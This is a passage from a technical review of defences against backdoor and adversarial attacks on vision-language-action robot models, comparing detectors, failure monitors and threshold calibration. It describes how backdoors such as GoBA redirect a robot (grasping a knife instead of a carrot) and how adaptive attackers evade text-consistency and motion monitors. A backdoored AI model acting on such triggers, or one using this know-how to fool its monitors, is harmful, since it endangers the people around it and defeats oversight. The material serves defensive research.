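| Detector | BadVLA AUROC | Detected | False alarms | GoBA AUROC | Detected | False alarms | DropVLA AUROC | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| STRIP | 0.770 | 22.57% | 0% | 0.940 | 4.00% | 0% | 0.749 | 0.80% | 2.00% |
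| TeCo | 0.251 | 0.57% | 7.71% | 0.662 | 5.71% | 0.86% | 0.673 | 6.00% | 1.60% |
| DeDe | 0.535 | 0.57% | 3.43% | 0.631 | 2.00% | 6.86% | 0.367 | 0% | 0% |
| DUP-MS | 0.001 | 0% | 0.29% | 0.841 | 4.86% | 0% | 0.570 | 1.60% | 2.00% |
| TrustVLA | 1.000 | 100% | 0.57% | 0.268 | 18.00% | 50.86% | 0.475 | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.033 | 0% | 43.71% | 0.336 | 42.86% | 42.86% | 0.638 | 20.00% | 16.80% |
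| RND | 0.448 | 1.43% | 8.57% | 0.189 | 0.57% | 37.43% | 0.592 | 16.80% | 30.40% |
| ReDiffuser | 1.000 | 100% | 4.00% | 0.626 | 15.14% | 0.29% | 0.716 | 22.80% | 0% |
| LogpZO | 0.503 | 0% | 2.86% | 0.138 | 0.29% | 41.43% | 0.315 | 10.00% | 40.00% |
| FIPER | 0.000 | 0% | 1.71% | 0.297 | 5.14% | 1.14% | 0.955 | 26.00% | 0% |
| TMT | 1.000 | 100% | 0.57% | 0.983 | 83.43% | 8.57% | 1.000 | 73.60% | 0% |

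A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks, as STRIP did on GoBA. On new tasks, its AUROC was 0.940, but it caught only 4% of the attacks. When the team fitted it on all tasks, the AUROC hardly changed, at 0.949, but the detection rate rose to 80.4% with 3% false alarms. STRIP separated attacked from normal rollouts about equally well both times, so the low detection rate on new tasks came from the threshold.

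Deep SVDD raised alarms on 42.86% of GoBA's attacked rollouts and on the same share of normal ones. That is three sevenths, so it probably flagged every rollout of three of the seven tasks, with or without the trigger, because those tasks were new to it. FIPER's AUROC of 0.000 on BadVLA means the attacked rollouts scored lower than the normal ones practically every time. Reversing the score would have separated the two almost perfectly, but it would have made FIPER fail on DropVLA.

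Many of the competing detectors perform better when none of the tasks are new. In that setting, LogpZO detected 99.6% of GoBA rollouts but raised false alarms in 11.6% of normal ones. FIPER detected every DropVLA rollout, with a false alarm rate of 6.88% and an average delay of more than 35 queries. Several detectors are therefore usable for a robot that repeats a few fixed jobs, but far fewer for a general household robot.

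*TMT* describes its comparison as post hoc, meaning that the team chose the analysis after the fact. Choices made after seeing results can unintentionally favour a new method. The team also adapted the competing methods itself and used only part of some, such as one of FIPER's two components. TMT's lead on GoBA and DropVLA is probably too large for these choices to explain, but another group needs to confirm the exact rates. The three attacks date from 2025, before TMT existed, so none was designed to evade it.

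In the real-arm test, the team fitted the detectors on two pick-and-place tasks with π0.5 and tested them on two others under GoBA. TMT caught every attacked rollout without a false alarm. The false-alarm percentages in this test are consistent with 60 normal rollouts, so the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. RND, which here reads only the robot's own state, did equally well. In simulation, it had caught none of the GoBA attacks on π0.5 and had raised false alarms in almost a quarter of normal rollouts. The real attack was evidently much easier to detect, perhaps because reaching for the knife took the arm somewhere it never normally went. The team left out STRIP and TeCo because they query the VLA several times for each image, which was too slow for the arm. TMT's input network needs about 3 milliseconds.

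### TrustVLA's compact footprint

TrustVLA detected BadVLA as well as TMT did, but it failed on the other two attacks. The reason lies in what it measures. At every layer, Fu and colleagues pass each token through the model's output layer, which gives a number for each of the *V* entries in the model's vocabulary. They treat these numbers as evidence and convert the total into an uncertainty:

*U* = *V* / (*S* + *V*)

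*S* is the total evidence plus *V*. With almost no evidence, *U* is close to 0.5, and it falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates. In a normal image, *U* varies from region to region, but in the models poisoned with BadVLA or INFUSE, the trigger makes it almost uniform. Fu and colleagues suggest that the trigger adds the same large component to many tokens, which masks the differences between them.

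The detector's score is the sum of three parts: how far the uncertainty has collapsed, how much evidence has built up, and how widely the uncertainty varies across the image at the first layer. The threshold comes from normal rollouts only. After an alarm, TrustVLA looks for a small region of the image responsible for it. It picks out cells that receive more attention in the late layers than in the network as a whole, hides them a few at a time, and recalculates the score. If hiding at most 16 cells, about 6% of the image, brings the score back below the threshold, Fu and colleagues call the region a compact causal footprint. TrustVLA fills it in from the surrounding picture and lets the robot continue. If no such region exists, it switches to a fail-safe mode.

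In the group's own tests, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 BadVLA rollouts and all 2,000 INFUSE rollouts. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 normal rollouts for each attack. On normal images, it added 6 to 21 milliseconds to a query that took roughly 100. Harmless white and grey patches didn't set it off in 40 rollouts, so it wasn't reacting to just any patch. On a real robot arm, the trigger reduced success to 1 in 30 on each of two tasks, and the repaired images raised it to 15 and 24 in 30.

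Fu and colleagues also tested TrustVLA against a backdoor trained to imitate normal internal features. It still detected all 50 attacked rollouts at each of two settings. This test goes further than most studies of backdoor detection, but it covers only one task suite and one way of hiding a backdoor.

GoBA and DropVLA probably don't cause the kind of internal disturbance that TrustVLA is designed to detect. BadVLA's training is designed to push the model's representation of a triggered image away from that of a normal one, which creates a large, uniform disturbance. GoBA trains the model on demonstrations of handling the trigger object, so the model may process it like any other object it has to pick up. DropVLA's trigger is partly a word, which masking the image can't hide, and its effect is limited to the gripper. The unfamiliar tasks explain only part of the failure. Fitting TrustVLA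 on all tasks raised its detection rate from 18% to 18.6% on GoBA and from 0.4% to 10% on DropVLA, with false alarms in about 22% of normal rollouts in both cases.

Fu and colleagues say their claims don't cover non-visual triggers or triggers that form part of the task. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the arm's starting position as the trigger, so there would be nothing in the image to mask.

Defences for ordinary vision-language models also work better against some attacks than others. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested two defences that work while the model is running, PurMM and CleanSight. Both completely stopped the BadNet backdoor, but the TrojVLM backdoor still succeeded in 50.0% of cases with PurMM and 11.7% with CleanSight.

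### Bera and the repair of triggered images

Bera, which Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) present in *When Attention Betrays*, relies on a related observation. In the backdoored models they studied, attention in the early layers was much the same with and without the trigger, but in the later layers it shifted away from the objects the robot needed and toward the trigger.

Bera first measures each image token's Mahalanobis distance from tokens in successful normal rollouts and marks those that are unusually far away. It then groups the tokens by how much attention they receive in the middle and late layers, and keeps only the marked tokens in the group with the most attention. A separate network, trained to reconstruct partly hidden pictures, fills in the corresponding areas of the image, and the VLA acts on the repaired version. Requiring both conditions makes sense because a harmless object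 may meet only one of them, such as a new tablecloth that is unfamiliar but gets little attention, or a familiar mug that gets a lot.

Li and colleagues tested Bera on real robots with a checkerboard trigger that covered a tenth of the camera's view. On OpenVLA, the attack success rate fell from 90–96.67%, depending on the task, to 3.33–6.67%. On another VLA, DexGraspVLA, it fell from a similar level to 3.33–13.33%. The success rate under normal conditions dropped by no more than 3.33 percentage points. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so 3.33% is one successful attack, and the true rate behind that figure could plausibly be as high as 17%.

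With the trigger in view, DexGraspVLA completed 74.17% of its tasks after repair, so stopping the attack did not always save the task. Bera was also less effective against a red bottle cap, which blended into the scene, than against the checkerboard. This is a serious weakness because an attacker can choose an object that blends in. The study measures how often the attack and the task succeed, so it gives little indication of how well Bera would work as an alarm.

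TMT also tests a way to repair the model itself, by training a copy to respond to triggered images as the original responds to the same scene without the trigger. Task success with the trigger present rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and success without it changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The training needs matching images with and without the trigger, so the owner must first identify the trigger.

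### Low-cost activation probes

Horiba and colleagues trained a probe that recognizes patches from a VLA's activations. Other probes detect what the robot is about to do, which might expose an attack like GoBA more directly than measuring unfamiliarity.

*Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trains a probe on successful rollouts to predict which target the robot intends to grasp. If the user asked for the carrot and the probe predicted the knife, the robot could stop before touching it. The paper also extracts attention maps that show which parts of the image are driving the next action. Both methods reuse numbers the VLA has already computed, so they need little extra computation. Checks that need more computation run only when the quicker ones find a broken rule, the wrong target or an uncertain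 movement. In simulation, this ran up to 40% faster than a system that always runs every check, but that result doesn't show how many backdoors the probe would catch.

*ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how such a probe works. The researchers recorded 50,000 examples of activations from layer 8 of OpenVLA-OFT, together with the true positions of the relevant objects in the simulator, and trained a small network to predict the positions from the activations. A simple rule compares the prediction with the gripper's movement and treats the grasp as failed if the gripper has risen and the object hasn't. Corrections based on this comparison raised the success rate under altered conditions from 69.6% to 74.1%. The model often represented the object's position correctly while the arm went to a place memorized in training, so activations can contain correct information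 that the robot's motion does not reflect.

Speed is a large part of the appeal of reading the model's internal activations. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the VLA's own attention to help the arm avoid obstacles, because querying a separate vision-language model is too slow to repeat during a movement.

Probes can also perform much better in tests than in use. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle and trained a probe to recognize the steps just before a failure. The probe's AUROC was 0.972, but it fell to 0.689 when they shifted the image instead, without retraining the probe. The probe also gave an average of 3.32 warnings per rollout with unaltered images. Some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100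 such rollouts.

Even the 0.972 is probably too high, because training and testing used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Mahato and Ren acknowledge this and describe the result as a separation found in hindsight. They studied failures rather than attacks, but a backdoor probe tested only on the scenes used to train it would have the same problem.

### Who can use these methods

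These detectors need the model's activations and attention maps, which a laboratory or company can record if it runs an open model such as OpenVLA on its own computers. A customer who sends camera images to a remote service and receives movement commands cannot record them, so only the provider could run the detector. The customer would have to trust the same supply chain through which the backdoor might have arrived.

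The owner also needs normal rollouts recorded without the trigger in the room, because otherwise the detector may learn to accept the trigger. Calibrating on more samples can also reduce false alarms. In a test on stored features, TrustVLA's false-alarm rate was 17.2% with five normal samples and 2.5% with 40.

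## Watching what the robot says, does and achieves

A customer who can't read a model's activations can still watch what the robot writes about its plans, how it moves, and whether it completes the task. Some monitors check whether the instruction, the written reasoning and the motion agree, since a mismatch could mean that someone has tampered with one of them. Others look for signs that the robot is failing or behaving unusually, whatever the cause. Researchers designed the failure monitors to detect missed grasps and dropped objects, so these monitors may not detect attacks.

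### Comparing the written plan with the instruction

DeepThinkVLA is a VLA that writes a short plan in words before it moves. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam tested a monitor that scores this text for agreement:

*s* = 0.5 *E* + 0.2 *D* + 0.15 *G* + 0.15 *P*

*E* measures whether the plan mentions the same object as the instruction, *D* whether its direction words fit the movement, *G* whether its words about grasping and releasing fit the task, and *P* whether the text is a well-formed sentence. A low score is suspicious. If the user asks for the tomato sauce and the plan mentions the butter instead, *E* drops to 0 and the total can't exceed 0.5.

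The monitor's AUROC of 0.996 against a simple swap of the named object came entirely from *E*, since the other three terms each had an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance. In practice the monitor checks whether the plan mentions the right object by searching for the 29 object names used in LIBERO, and it hardly depends on what the arm does.

This makes the check easy to avoid. Against an attacker who knew the check, its AUROC fell to 0.493. The share of complete attacked rollouts that raised an alarm fell from 98.9% to 5.5%, slightly below the 6.3% for normal rollouts, and the attack did just as much damage as before.

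The damage was small in both cases. Corrupting the object's name lowered task success by only about 8 percentage points, so the arm usually went to the right object even when the plan named the wrong one. An alarm from this monitor is therefore good evidence that someone has changed the text, but weak evidence that the robot is about to do something wrong.

### Why image attacks escape the check

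Attacks on the camera image got past the monitor without any special effort to evade it. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam tried five strengths of an attack that makes small, calculated changes to the pixels, and the monitor's AUROC ranged from 0.551 to 0.692. At the strength with the lowest AUROC, the monitor's performance was close to chance, while the attack cut the robot's task success from 93.0% to 55.8%. Heavy random noise gave an AUROC of 0.463.

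The plan and the motion both depend on the same internal representation of the image, so an attack that corrupts it can leave them consistent with each other but wrong about the scene. Suppose an attack makes the model mistake a soup can for the tomato sauce. The plan is still "pick up the tomato sauce", which matches the instruction, but the arm moves towards the soup can.

The measurements support this explanation. The average agreement score was 0.867 without an attack, and no image attack or noise level changed it by more than 0.022. The paper also gives a theoretical limit of 0.133 on the change, but that limit applies only to increases, from 0.867 to the maximum of 1. An attack would be expected to lower agreement, and the paper gives no reason why the score couldn't fall by much more than 0.133. The measured change is better evidence, though it comes from one model in simulation.

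To catch such an attack, a monitor needs information that the attacker hasn't corrupted, such as the joint readings in the visual consistency check. It can't rely on text that the VLA generates from the manipulated image.

### Using agreement to choose better actions

Comparing a robot's stated plan with its movements can also help when there is no attack. *Do What You Say* addresses cases where the plan is right but the arm does something else, such as grasping the cream cheese when the plan is to grasp the soup. Its method, SEAL, chooses among ten simulated action sequences for each step of the plan. GPT-4o checks the first image of the rollout and the predicted final image against the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence found to match.

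On familiar LIBERO tasks, SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of rollouts. On new combinations of familiar tasks, it improved on earlier methods by up to 15%. When the background and camera position changed, it succeeded in 45% of rollouts, over 17 percentage points better than the next-best method. These results benefit from nearly perfect forecasts, because the team predicted outcomes using copies of the simulator. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them.

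SEAL raises no alarm, and it assumes that the plan is mostly correct. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary errors, since the written plans were always correct on familiar tasks in one test. But if a planted note has changed the plan, SEAL could make matters worse by helping the robot carry out the attacker's plan more reliably. A rollout in which none of the ten sequences passes might be worth an alarm, but someone would first have to measure how often that happens for harmless reasons.

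### A combined monitor and a misleading measure

Since the text check alone misses image attacks, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam combined it with a measure of unusual motion:

*s*ₜ = α(1 − φₜ) + (1 − α)ψₜ

Here φₜ is the agreement score at step *t*, and ψₜ ranks the motion by how far it is from normal motions in the same task. A ψₜ of 0.95 means the motion is more unusual than 95% of them. The weight α sets the balance between the two scores. The monitor uses only the text at α = 1 and only the motion at α = 0.

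The team set the threshold so that about 8% of normal rollouts would raise a false alarm, then applied the monitor to 600 recorded rollouts under a strong image attack. They assumed that the robot stops at the first alarm, so a rollout counted as a success only if the robot completed the task and the monitor raised no alarm. The robot succeeded in 49.8% of these rollouts without the monitor and 42.2% with the monitor using equal weights.

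No monitor could have raised the success rate under this rule, so the result doesn't show that the defence failed. Stopping can turn a success into a failure but never the reverse. The highest possible success rate is 49.8%, which a monitor would get by never raising an alarm.

The table gives the results for all five weights. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is all alarms minus the successes lost, which leaves the alarms in rollouts that would have failed anyway.

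| Weight on the text (α) | False alarms per normal rollout | Alarms per attacked rollout | Success with the monitor | Failing attacked rollouts that it stopped |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.5% | 19.8% | 42.2% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 9.5% | 40.8% | 36.7% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 27.7% | 42.2% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 9.0% | 23.7% | 42.8% | 33% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 4.2% | 48.8% | 6% |

The text-only monitor is nearly useless, since it raised an alarm in 4.2% of attacked rollouts and 3.7% of normal ones, yet it has the highest task success rate of the five settings. The setting with the lowest success rate stopped more than half of the rollouts that were going to fail.

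Even the last column doesn't measure harm avoided. A robot may fail without causing harm, for example by missing a mug it reaches for, and an alarm may come too late, after the robot has dropped the mug. To find out whether the monitor prevented harm, a study would have to count collisions, dropped objects and contact with the wrong things, and check how many happened after the first alarm.

The problem is clearest with RD-VLA, a model that reasons through repeated internal calculations instead of words. Under the same attack, the motion score raised an alarm in every rollout, but the success rate was 0% with or without the monitor. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam conclude that the monitor's ability to detect attacks carried over to this model, but its usefulness for the task did not. For an owner worried about safety, however, the monitor's purpose is to stop an arm that is moving wildly and certain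 to fail.

With equal weights, the monitor reduced success under normal conditions by about 8 percentage points. When the attacker also took the motion score into account, the monitor's AUROC fell from 0.895 to 0.669 in one task suite and from 0.903 to 0.790 in another. The team did not test an attacker who adapts to both parts at once. Such an attacker would probably lower these figures further.

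### How a bad baseline produced a gain of 24.6 points

The same study shows that comparing monitors can mislead when they are not set for the same false-alarm rate. In one such comparison, the combined monitor appeared to raise task success by 24.6 percentage points over the text-only one. The text-only monitor had a fixed threshold of 0.7, at which it stopped 40% to 67% of normal rollouts, five to eight times the intended rate.

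Suppose 50 of 100 attacked rollouts would succeed if no monitor stopped them. A badly tuned baseline monitor that stops half of all rollouts at random would leave about 25 successes. A new monitor that leaves 45 would appear to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, even though using no monitor would leave 50 successes.

When Trinh, Akhtar and Azam set both monitors' thresholds to target a false-alarm rate of 8%, the combined monitor's success rate was 6.6 points lower than the text-only monitor's. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the actual false-alarm rates were 8.5% and 3.7%. The team left the 24.6-point gain out of its main results and explained where it came from, which helps readers recognize the same error in other studies. A claimed improvement in task success means little unless the study also reports the result with no monitor and each monitor's false-alarm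 rate.

### Signs of failure in activations and observations

Failure detectors don't need to know what the robot wrote, or whether it wrote anything. *SAFE* (2025) builds on the finding that, in some VLAs, the activations of failing rollouts resemble each other even when the tasks differ. A small network *g* reads the last-layer activations *e* at each policy query. The function σ converts its output into a number between 0 and 1, and the detector adds these numbers up:

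*s*ₜ = σ(*g*(*e*₁)) + σ(*g*(*e*₂)) + … + σ(*g*(*e*ₜ))

If each normal query adds 0.1 to the score, the score after 20 queries is 2. If the robot drops a pot after the tenth query and each later query adds 0.8, the score after 20 queries is 9. A second version of SAFE replaces the sum with a network with a memory.

SAFE learns from both successful and failed rollouts. Each rollout needs only one label, success or failure, so nobody has to mark when it went wrong. The detector adds less than a millisecond per query but, like the backdoor detectors, requires access to the model's internals.

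Collecting failures can be expensive or dangerous, and no collection will include every kind. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only successful rollouts. It compares several scores within its framework, FAIL-Detect, and the new score, LogpZO, performed most consistently.

LogpZO uses a network that learns to transform observations from successful behaviour into ordinary random noise. An observation consists of image features and the robot's own state. The score is the squared length of the transformed observation *Z*:

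*s* = ‖*Z*‖²

In ordinary noise, values near zero are common and large values are rare. If *Z* had only two numbers, a familiar observation might become (0.5, −1), which gives a score of 0.5² + (−1)² = 1.25. An unfamiliar one might become (3, 4), which gives 3² + 4² = 25. The real vectors are much longer, but the score is calculated the same way.

This is another measure of unfamiliarity, and it may depend little on the camera images. Xu and colleagues noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. Those facts can be enough to detect a dropped object, but relying on them would be a serious weakness in a detector of manipulated images.

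### Signs of failure in the robot's motion

Unfamiliar surroundings don't always cause a failure, so some detectors also measure how uncertain the robot's next movement is. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the proposed motions are uncertain. It measures unfamiliarity by applying RND to the robot model's own image features. It measures uncertainty by having the model propose many action chunks for the same observation and calculating their entropy, the measure that Jedi applies to pixels.

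Entropy works better here than variance because a robot often has several good options. For example, a robot might generate ten proposals for passing an obstacle, five going 10 centimetres to the left and five going 10 centimetres to the right. The variance is large, at 100 cm², but the entropy is only 1 bit because there are just two choices. If the proposals are instead spread evenly between 4.5 centimetres left and 4.5 centimetres right, the robot is likely to hit the obstacle. The variance then falls to 8.25 cm², while the entropy rises to 3.3 bits if each proposal falls into its own bin.

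FIPER adds up each signal over a short recent period, so one odd frame is less likely to trigger an alarm. The table compares its rule with an alternative that needs only one of the two signals, for two kinds of threshold. It gives the time of the alarm as a fraction of the longest allowed rollout.

| Signals required | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms per successful rollout | Time of alarm |
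|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both | Changes during the rollout | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both | Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Either | Changes during the rollout | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |
| Either | Constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |

Requiring both signals makes FIPER much more selective, but it still raises a false alarm in 35% of successful rollouts, which is far too many for a household robot. A robot doing 50 jobs a day would raise about 17 false alarms daily. Römer and colleagues also chose the threshold type and the length of the recent period based on results on the test tasks, so an owner should expect somewhat worse performance on other tasks.

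Another sign of trouble is a robot that keeps changing its mind, so to speak, from one query to the next. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, measure this with STAC, one of the two parts of Sentinel. Suppose each action chunk contains ten motions and the robot carries out four before the next query. The last six motions of the old chunk and the first six of the new one then cover the same moments. STAC samples many versions of each chunk, calculates the statistical distance between the two sets over these shared moments, and adds up the distances during the rollout:

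*η* = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ⱼ

The distance is large when a robot first plans to pass an obstacle on the left and then on the right, but it stays small when the robot keeps to one plan, even if that plan is wrong.

### Watching for progress on the task

STAC can miss failures in which the robot stalls, drifts away or puts the object in the wrong place without hesitating. Sentinel's other part, a vision-language model, watches for these. It receives a video of the rollout so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and decides whether the robot is still making progress. Sentinel stops the robot if either part raises an alarm.

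In tests where most failures were of this steady kind, STAC alone caught 44% of them, and adding the video check raised this to 93%. The combination added 7 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to check the video. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a stuck robot usually needs no urgent intervention, and they use STAC to detect erratic movement quickly.

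On a real robot that had to push a chair into place, Sentinel detected all ten failed rollouts and raised a false alarm in one of ten successful ones. With so few rollouts, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 74% and the false-alarm rate over 40%. The study used models from 2024, and a current vision-language model would probably judge the videos better and faster. In 2026, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* still made the same distinction between erratic behaviour and lack of progress.

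### Results on ordinary failures

The table summarizes the four systems. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful rollouts without a false alarm, so guessing gives 50%.

| System | Signal | Rollouts it learns from | Robot models tested | Result on ordinary failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Activations in the last layer | Successful and failed | VLAs | AUROC of 0.78 on new tasks in simulation, at most 0.64 on a real arm |
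| FAIL-Detect, including LogpZO | Mainly unfamiliar observations | Successful only | Models trained for one task | Balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar observations and uncertain motion | 10 to 50 successful | Models trained for one task | Balanced accuracy of 78% |
| Sentinel | Inconsistent motion or lack of progress | 10 to 50 successful | Models trained for one task | 93% of steady failures detected in simulation |

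FAIL-Detect's figures are optimistic because they use whichever score did best in each setting, whereas an owner has to choose one score in advance. SAFE's results on the real arm are the most sobering because they come from a large VLA facing new tasks, which is how people would use a general-purpose robot. SAFE suggests that failures in the real tests were too varied to produce a common pattern in the activations.

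The systems can't be ranked from these numbers, since the tasks and robot models differ. Each also tends to do best in the study that introduced it. In one simulated task, Agia and colleagues found that STAC detected 99% of erratic failures, with false alarms in 6% of successful rollouts. In the study by Römer and colleagues, STAC's balanced accuracy averaged only 68%. In *SAFE*, its AUROC on new tasks was 0.853 for the VLA π0-FAST but 0.479 for π0, which is no better than guessing. That test used 10 samples per query because large VLAs take too long to produce more, while the original method can use 256. STAC doesn't work with the original OpenVLA, which outputs one motion at a time and so has no overlapping chunks.

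Another reason for caution is that rollout length can inflate an AUROC. In LIBERO, failed rollouts always run until the time limit. The SAFE team corrected for this in its LIBERO tests by cutting all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest. Römer and colleagues compared sums over a whole rollout with sums over a short recent period and found that the longer sums distinguished failures mainly by how long the rollouts lasted. Xu and colleagues likewise found that STAC usually raised its alarm after the time the robot would have needed to complete the task successfully.

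Harmless changes also cause many false alarms. Xu and colleagues trained one robot to wipe up spills with white and grey towels, then gave it a green one. In another test, they crumpled a towel that the robot had to fold and put a blue spatula beside it. With thresholds set under the original conditions, some scores marked nearly every successful rollout as a failure. The team points out that these successes were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable, but the same response to a green towel would be hard to justify in an attack detector.

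### When an attack looks like success

A failure detector can help detect attacks that disrupt the robot's behaviour. An arm that shakes, freezes or repeatedly misses its target looks much the same to a monitor whether the cause is an adversarial patch or a worn joint. SAFE raised an alarm when a real arm froze, and Sentinel's progress check is designed to detect stalling. Limits on speed and force miss such attacks, so failure detectors are a useful addition to them.

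An attack should be harder to detect if it makes the robot pursue the wrong goal competently. In the GoBA demonstration, the arm picked up a knife when the user had asked for a carrot. STAC's score would stay low if each chunk of actions agreed with the last. If the backdoored model consistently chose the knife, the entropy of its proposed motions would also be low, so FIPER would not raise an alarm even in an unfamiliar scene. SAFE learned to recognise failure from missed grasps, slipping objects and unstable movements, and a clean grasp of the wrong object may resemble none of these.

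The backdoor experiments in *TMT* offer only limited support for this. On new tasks, ReDiffuser's detector caught every rollout in which BadVLA disrupted the robot's behaviour, but only 15% of those in which GoBA redirected it. The other four failure and anomaly detectors did poorly against both attacks. All five caught more GoBA rollouts on familiar tasks, where even a competent movement towards the wrong object can look unusual. *TMT* tested only the part of FIPER that measures how unfamiliar observations are. FIPER's full rule also requires uncertain motion, so with the same threshold for unfamiliarity it could not have caught more attacks.

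Requiring two signals to raise the alarm also helps an adaptive attacker, who has to suppress only one of them. If either signal is enough, the attacker has to suppress both, but the detector also produces the false alarms shown in the FIPER table. A rule that works well for accidents can therefore be a poor choice for security, because an attacker can deliberately target the weaker signal.

Sentinel's progress check is the most promising of these methods for detecting that a robot is pursuing the wrong goal, because it compares the robot's behaviour with the task the user set. It uses a separate vision-language model, which wouldn't share a backdoor hidden in the VLA. If the arm lifts a knife when the task is to put a carrot in a pot, that model should be able to recognise from video that this isn't progress. But Agia and colleagues tested the check only on accidental failures. It also relies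 on camera images, so a planted note or a patch might mislead the monitor as well as the robot. In one simulated task, its alarms came after an average of 21 seconds, by which time the arm could already be holding the knife.

Some attacks don't make the task fail. A robot might put a mug in the sink as instructed but, on the way, push a glass off the counter as an attacker intended. A detector trained only to predict whether the mug will reach the sink would correctly predict success and raise no alarm.

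Conversely, most failures have nothing to do with an attacker. In the SAFE experiments, π0 failed in 14.8% of rollouts on LIBERO's long tasks and OpenVLA in 46.3%. Suppose a robot fails in only 5% of normal rollouts, and an attacker interferes with one rollout in a thousand. Over a thousand rollouts, a perfect failure detector would raise about 50 alarms for ordinary failures and at most one for the attack. Stopping the robot may be right each time, but about 98% of the alarms would be wrong if they all reported an attack.

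## When a score should become an alarm

A detector's score is of little use to an owner until someone sets the threshold at which it raises an alarm. If the threshold is too low, the robot keeps interrupting people with false alarms, and if it is too high, the alarm comes late or never. Designers usually have no examples of the attack they will face, so most set the threshold from normal rollouts alone.

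### Setting a threshold from normal rollouts

The owner runs the robot under normal conditions and records the score at every policy query. The owner then usually takes the highest score from each rollout and sets the threshold at a high quantile of these maxima. With 100 normal rollouts, a threshold between the highest and second-highest maximum would have raised an alarm in one of them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the 0.9 quantile, while *TMT* uses the 0.99 quantile plus a margin for one of its two scores.

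The method uses each rollout's maximum score because a single crossing anywhere in the rollout raises the alarm. If the threshold were instead the 99th percentile of all individual scores, a normal rollout with 100 queries would contain one crossing on average. If the queries were independent, 63% of these rollouts would raise a false alarm. Scores within a rollout are related, so the actual rate is harder to calculate. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* avoids this problem by calibrating on whole rollouts.

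A constant threshold has to be above the highest normal score, even if scores get that high only at certain moments, such as during a grasp. It may therefore be too lenient for the rest of the task. *SAFE* instead varies the threshold during the rollout, based on how the score normally develops in successful attempts.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration is a slightly more careful way to choose the quantile, and it comes with a guarantee. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, describe the rule for a constant threshold. The owner chooses the highest acceptable false-alarm rate per rollout, α, and sorts the maxima of *n* normal rollouts from lowest to highest. The threshold is the *k*-th of these, where

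*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 rollouts and α = 5%, 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, so *k* is 49 and the threshold is the second-highest maximum. If a new normal rollout is like the other 50, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. This argument works for any detector and any distribution of scores.

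The owner cannot guarantee a low false-alarm rate from a small sample. The lowest possible α is 1/(*n* + 1), so a limit of 1% requires at least 99 normal rollouts and a limit of 0.1% requires 999. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successful rollouts for calibration in their tests on a real arm, so they could not set a limit below about 7%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the plain quantile without the correction and therefore describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

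The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of rollouts an owner might record. In simulation, Podolinsky and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 20% and got 19.2% on average on familiar tasks, but only 57% of the individual runs stayed within the limit. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that produced random numbers could satisfy it and still be useless against attacks.

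### How new conditions and attackers break the guarantee

The ranking argument assumes that the calibration rollouts and later normal rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new task breaks this assumption. Podolinsky and colleagues set a target false-alarm rate of 20%, but on tasks absent from calibration the rate averaged 37.2%, and only 3 of 14 runs met the target.

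New lighting can do the same by raising every score when nothing is wrong. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in the operator's behaviour as other causes. Römer and colleagues set false-alarm targets between 1% and 10% for FIPER, but it raised false alarms in 13% to 35% of successful rollouts, depending on the type of threshold. The 35% came from a threshold with no conformal guarantee. The other types have one in theory, but the tests included altered objects and starting positions, and the team had used the same rollouts to train and calibrate the detector.

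Podolinsky and colleagues also tried a stricter procedure, Learn-then-Test, which looks for a threshold that meets both a false-alarm target and a detection target, and returns none if it can't find one. When they required at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% of failures caught in time, it found a threshold in 7 of 14 runs, and five of those seven met the false-alarm target on new tasks. With a false-alarm target of 10%, it found no threshold in any run. Such a result is useful because the owner learns before deployment that the detector isn't good enough. But the procedure needs examples of failures. To detect attacks, it would need attacked rollouts, and its guarantee would cover only attacks like those.

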